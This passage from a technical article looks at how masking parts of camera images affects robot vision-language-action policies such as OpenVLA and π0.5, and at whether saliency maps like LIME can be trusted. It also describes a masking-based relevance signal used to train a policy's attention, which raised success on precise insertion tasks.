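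The policies rely on different inputs. OpenVLA almost never succeeded without a view of the robot, whatever replaced the masked pixels. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed to see the gripper, perhaps because it can get the arm's position from other inputs. For π0.5, the gripper seemed either essential or nearly irrelevant, depending on the colour used to cover it. On the tasks about choosing the right object, π0.5 succeeded 3.2% of the time with the gripper painted in the background colour and 97.4% of the time with it painted black.

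This is probably because a black patch in the shape of the gripper still shows where the gripper is. Filling that area with the background colour removes the outline too. LIME could have the same problem if a superpixel closely fits the gripper and is replaced with black. The map would then show that the gripper's texture and colour don't matter, and a reader could easily conclude that its position doesn't matter either.

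With X-VLA, another policy that Shi and colleagues tested, painting the target in the background colour lowered success on the object tasks only from 98.6% to 94.2%. X-VLA may have learned in training where the target usually stands, or may infer its position from the rest of the scene. A faithful map for this policy might therefore give the target little importance, even though a person would expect the target to be the brightest spot.

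Because the masks stay in place for the whole episode, these tests can't show when the policy needs an object. The researchers also chose which parts of the scene to mask themselves, rather than using a saliency map's ranking. To test LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE in this way, one would hide the regions that each method ranks highest, let the robot continue, and compare the drop in success rate with the drop from hiding random regions of the same size.

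### Immediate changes as a training signal

The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that immediate sensitivity can be useful even though it is an incomplete guide to task success. They hid one camera view or one small image region at a time from a trained π0.5 policy and measured

relevance = prediction error with the region hidden − prediction error with the full image

The error is the distance between the policy's action and the action in a human expert's demonstration, whereas the Interventional Significance Score counts every change in movement. If hiding a distracting reflection moves the policy's action closer to the expert's, the Interventional Significance Score goes up, but the relevance in *ActGaze* is negative.

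Zhu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the relevant regions, then trained the policy further so that its attention matched those predictions. On four real-robot tasks, such as inserting a hose into an opening 0.4 mm wider than the hose, the success rate rose from 77.0% to 91.5%, with 200 attempts for each policy. If the attempts are independent, the difference is about four standard errors. The share of the policy's attention on regions people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%.

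A version without the masking signal succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts on two of the tasks, compared with 37 of 40 for the full method. Its network predicted nearly equal relevance everywhere, and training the policy to match those predictions probably made the policy worse. The comparison therefore shows that the masking signal is much better than a nearly uniform one, but not that each map was right.

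These tasks may also suit immediate sensitivity unusually well. When a connector is about to enter a socket with less than half a millimetre of clearance, the robot has little room to recover from a wrong movement, so the immediate error is closely linked to the final result. The improved policy did no better than the original on a LEGO assembly task under strong lighting, where each succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts.
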